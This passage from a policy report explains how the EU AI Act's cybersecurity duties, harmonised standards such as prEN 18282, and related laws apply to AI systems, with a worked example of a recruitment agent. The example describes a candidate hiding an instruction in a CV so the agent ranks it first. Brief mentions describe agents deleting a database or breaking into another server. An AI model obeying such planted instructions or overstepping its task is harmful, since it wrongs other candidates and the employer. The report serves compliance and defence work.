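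A public body can put the same requirement in a tender, where it applies to every bidder. If the tender names a standard, EU procurement law requires the public body to accept equivalent solutions. However, the bidder must prove equivalence, so a small company may find it cheaper to follow the standard.

In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care. A published standard is evidence of what careful companies do, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the appeals court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A company that met every mandatory requirement in EN 304 223 could also lose if it had ignored a cheap, well-known defence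 against prompt injection.

Legislators can make the outcome more predictable. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as SP 800-53 or the ISO/IEC 27000 family.

Britain has already turned one voluntary security code into law. In 2018 the government published a code for internet-connected consumer devices, which ETSI developed into the European standard EN 303 645. Since April 2024 British law has required manufacturers to avoid universal default passwords, accept reports of vulnerabilities and say how long they will provide updates. They can comply by meeting the matching provisions of the ETSI standard. ETSI has also developed the AI code into a European standard, though Parliament may never make it law.

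### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties on *high-risk* systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, or AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the official text of the security duty. Providers must design high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Paragraph 4 covers failures that can happen without an attacker, and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from interactions with people or other systems.

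Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The list does not mention prompt injection, but an outsider who injects instructions is trying to alter the system's output, so the general duty should cover it. If either paragraph covers an agent that exceeds its task without being attacked, it would be paragraph 4.

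The EU AI Act uses terms that an engineer cannot measure, such as "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The EU expects standards to supply most of the missing detail.

### From a request to a presumption

This division of labour dates from 1985. Under the *New Approach*, as the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains in an inquiry document, legislators set essential requirements and leave the technical details to standards. For the AI Act, the process works like this:

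1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, and the request covers ten areas, including cybersecurity.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text. Its experts apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings as observers but do not write the standard.
3. The national bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it, a stage called the *enquiry*. A second, formal vote normally follows.
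4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Systems that meet the standard then have a *presumption of conformity*.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the system does not comply. A provider may ignore the standard, but then has to demonstrate compliance with its own evidence. Under Article 40, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement.

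The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, reached the last step in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. The presumption does not cover cybersecurity. The Commission had asked for a new text because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act's, so certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not give the presumption.

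The remaining standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) attributes earlier delays to difficulty agreeing on what each standard should cover.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft standard can now be published directly after a positive enquiry, without the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are held for the next version. If a national body found a weak security test, the test could therefore remain in the first version, and companies that passed that test would still benefit from the presumption of conformity once the Commission had cited the standard.

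Under *Article 41*, the Commission can write *common specifications* itself if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no citation is likely within a reasonable period. These would bring the same presumption but be more binding, because a provider that departed from them would have to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

### The draft standard on cybersecurity

The standard intended for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, where "pr" marks a draft. Work began on 2 October 2024, according to *prEN 18282*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, shows that the enquiry began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. DIN (2026) accepted German comments until 15 July. After publication, the Commission would still have to review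 and cite the standard.

The draft and EN 304 223 both concern AI security, but they do different jobs:

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | ETSI | CEN and CENELEC's JTC 21 |
| Status | Published in December 2025 | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Legal purpose | None listed in the Estonian catalogue | To support Article 15(5) of the AI Act |
| Systems | AI systems generally | High-risk systems, though others may use it |
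| Conventional security, such as patching | Included | Left to other standards |
| Prompt injection | Mentioned in the introduction, but in no provision | Defined in its direct and indirect forms |
| Testing | Required, without a pass mark | A full clause, with a section on acceptance criteria |

According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works well enough. If the final text provides them, assessors will have criteria that EN 304 223 lacks. The draft's tests cover resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, leaks of confidential data and combined attacks by red teams. Testers also have to consider how much the attacker knows.

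The draft is less promising for agents. About eleven pages cover how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning and four other kinds of attack or weakness. Threats to generative models get one section of about a page, and no heading mentions agents. The standard is also meant to address only attempted attacks by unauthorised third parties, so it would offer little guidance on an agent that deletes a database by mistake.

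A provider that cannot reasonably use a technique may substitute another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This keeps the standard usable as methods change, but two providers could claim the same presumption with quite different protections.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models *with systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Article 15 covers a finished system and its resistance to manipulation, while Article 55 would also cover the theft of weights from a developer's servers.

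These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard. Providers can rely on a code of practice in the meantime, but the European Parliament's briefing says a code cannot give them a presumption of conformity.

### The new dates and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the regulation to 8 July and its publication to 24 July. The duties now apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

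Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay should give the standards committee time to finish. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns that the dates are fixed regardless of the standards. If prEN 18282 slips again, providers will have to meet Article 15 without it.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Its main duties, due to apply from 11 December 2027, require manufacturers to deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, use secure default settings and provide security updates. The draft standard prEN 18282 leaves out conventional security, which the Act covers, and takes its definition of cybersecurity risk from the Act.

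Where both laws apply, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act reduces the duplication. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. The company can therefore combine much of its paperwork, but it still has to deal with poisoning and prompt injection.

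### A recruitment agent sold in January 2028

A software firm launches an agent in the EU in January 2028. The agent reads CVs, ranks the candidates, writes to them and books interviews. A manager at the employer makes the final hiring decision.

The agent is a high-risk system because Annex III of the Act covers recruitment. The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not those that profile people, as this one does. The manager's involvement does not change the classification, according to draft Commission guidelines summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Splitting the agent into a reader, a ranker and a scheduler would not change it either, because the guidelines treat linked systems that serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

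The main duties and the relevant standards, as they stood in late 2026, are these:

| Duty | Article | Standard that could help | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Check data for bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Keep logs | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Give employers clear instructions | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
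| Allow human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Resist attacks | 15(5) | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Run a quality management system | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Tell candidates they are dealing with AI | 50 | None; Commission guidelines apply | Duty already in force |

The list of drafts comes from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. More of the drafts may have legal force by January 2028, but the firm can count only on EN 18286.

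A candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the agent to rank that CV first. The candidate may submit a CV, but nobody has authorised them to change the ranking, so this looks like an attack that Article 15(5) covers. The firm should test the agent on CVs with many such instructions, record how often they succeed, and limit what a successful one can do. If the Commission has cited prEN 18282 by then, the firm can follow its tests and claim the presumption. Otherwise, it can use ISO/IEC 27090 to identify threats and EN 304 223 to restrict the agent's access to email and calendars. Both standards would support the firm's case, but it would have to persuade the authority that they were enough.

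For recruitment systems, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance, so the firm does not need an outside assessor's approval before launch. The strength of its evidence matters mainly if an authority investigates. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendments extend simpler documentation and lower fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees that also stay under certain financial limits. The employer also has duties, including making sure that whoever oversees the agent is competent.

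If the firm also supplies a program that users install, such as a browser extension, the Cyber Resilience Act applies to that product and to the remote processing it depends on. The law would generally not cover an agent that is only a website. Article 55 applies to the developer of an underlying model with systemic risk, not to a firm that only builds a product on that model.

If the firm had put the same agent on the market in November 2027, the high-risk duties would have applied only after a significant change to its design. Two employers could then be using equally risky agents in 2028, with documented security tests for only one of them. The rule spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it rewards suppliers for launching just before the deadline.

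### Britain, the United States and China

Britain has no equivalent of Article 15. Its AI security code is voluntary, although the firm in the example would still have to protect candidates' data under British data protection law. A British supplier that sells the agent in the EU must comply with the AI Act there, and may build a single version for both markets.

American companies can also choose whether to follow NIST's guidance, while federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53. State laws add some duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights. A developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, which gives the company's policy legal force. The accord that six companies signed at the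 White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

China connects standards to regulation more directly. In 2024, a state-supervised committee known as TC260 issued basic security requirements for generative AI services to support rules the government had adopted the year before. A national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025. The "T" means it is formally a recommendation. However, companies that offer such services to the public often have to register them with the internet regulator. The regulator expects companies to assess themselves against these requirements as part of registration, so the standard is hard to ignore in practice.

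The 2024 text sets a pass mark, which ETSI avoided doing. A company must ask its model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The Chinese word for security also means safety, and much of the test concerns political and social content. A model could therefore pass it easily and still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

### Binding rules while the technology changes

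Supporters of binding rules can point to the people harmed when AI systems are insecure. A job candidate, for example, does not choose the employer's AI recruitment agent, has no contract with its supplier and cannot inspect its security, so market pressure protects the candidate less than the employer. Unless the law requires testing, a supplier that skips costly tests can also undercut one that performs them.

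Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed the problem. The delays support part of her case, because legislators adopted duties in 2024 before anyone had agreed how to measure compliance, then had to postpone them by 16 months for systems such as recruitment tools and by a year for products. The late standards show that the timetable was unrealistic, but they don't show that providers should have no duty to resist attacks.

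Technical detail also goes out of date. The New Approach is meant to solve this by keeping the law general and the standards easy to revise, but standards also take a long time to develop. If prEN 18282 appears on schedule, it will have taken 27 months, during which AI agents went from experiments to ordinary products. A company might keep an outdated defence because it still counts towards compliance with the cited standard.

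Another objection is that private organisations write the standards, and people affected by them may find it hard to see who influenced the text. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November that, after a complaint by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent. Cost is another barrier. DIN sells the draft of prEN 18282 from €149.80, while EN 304 223 is free. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest can require free access to them.

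These objections apply most to binding technical methods, such as a required filter. A general duty to test a system and keep evidence of the results would still work after most changes in the technology. So would a duty to report incidents, because a developer can report that its agent broke into someone else's server whatever model the agent used. Article 55 already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The American incident practices of October 2026 create no such duty.
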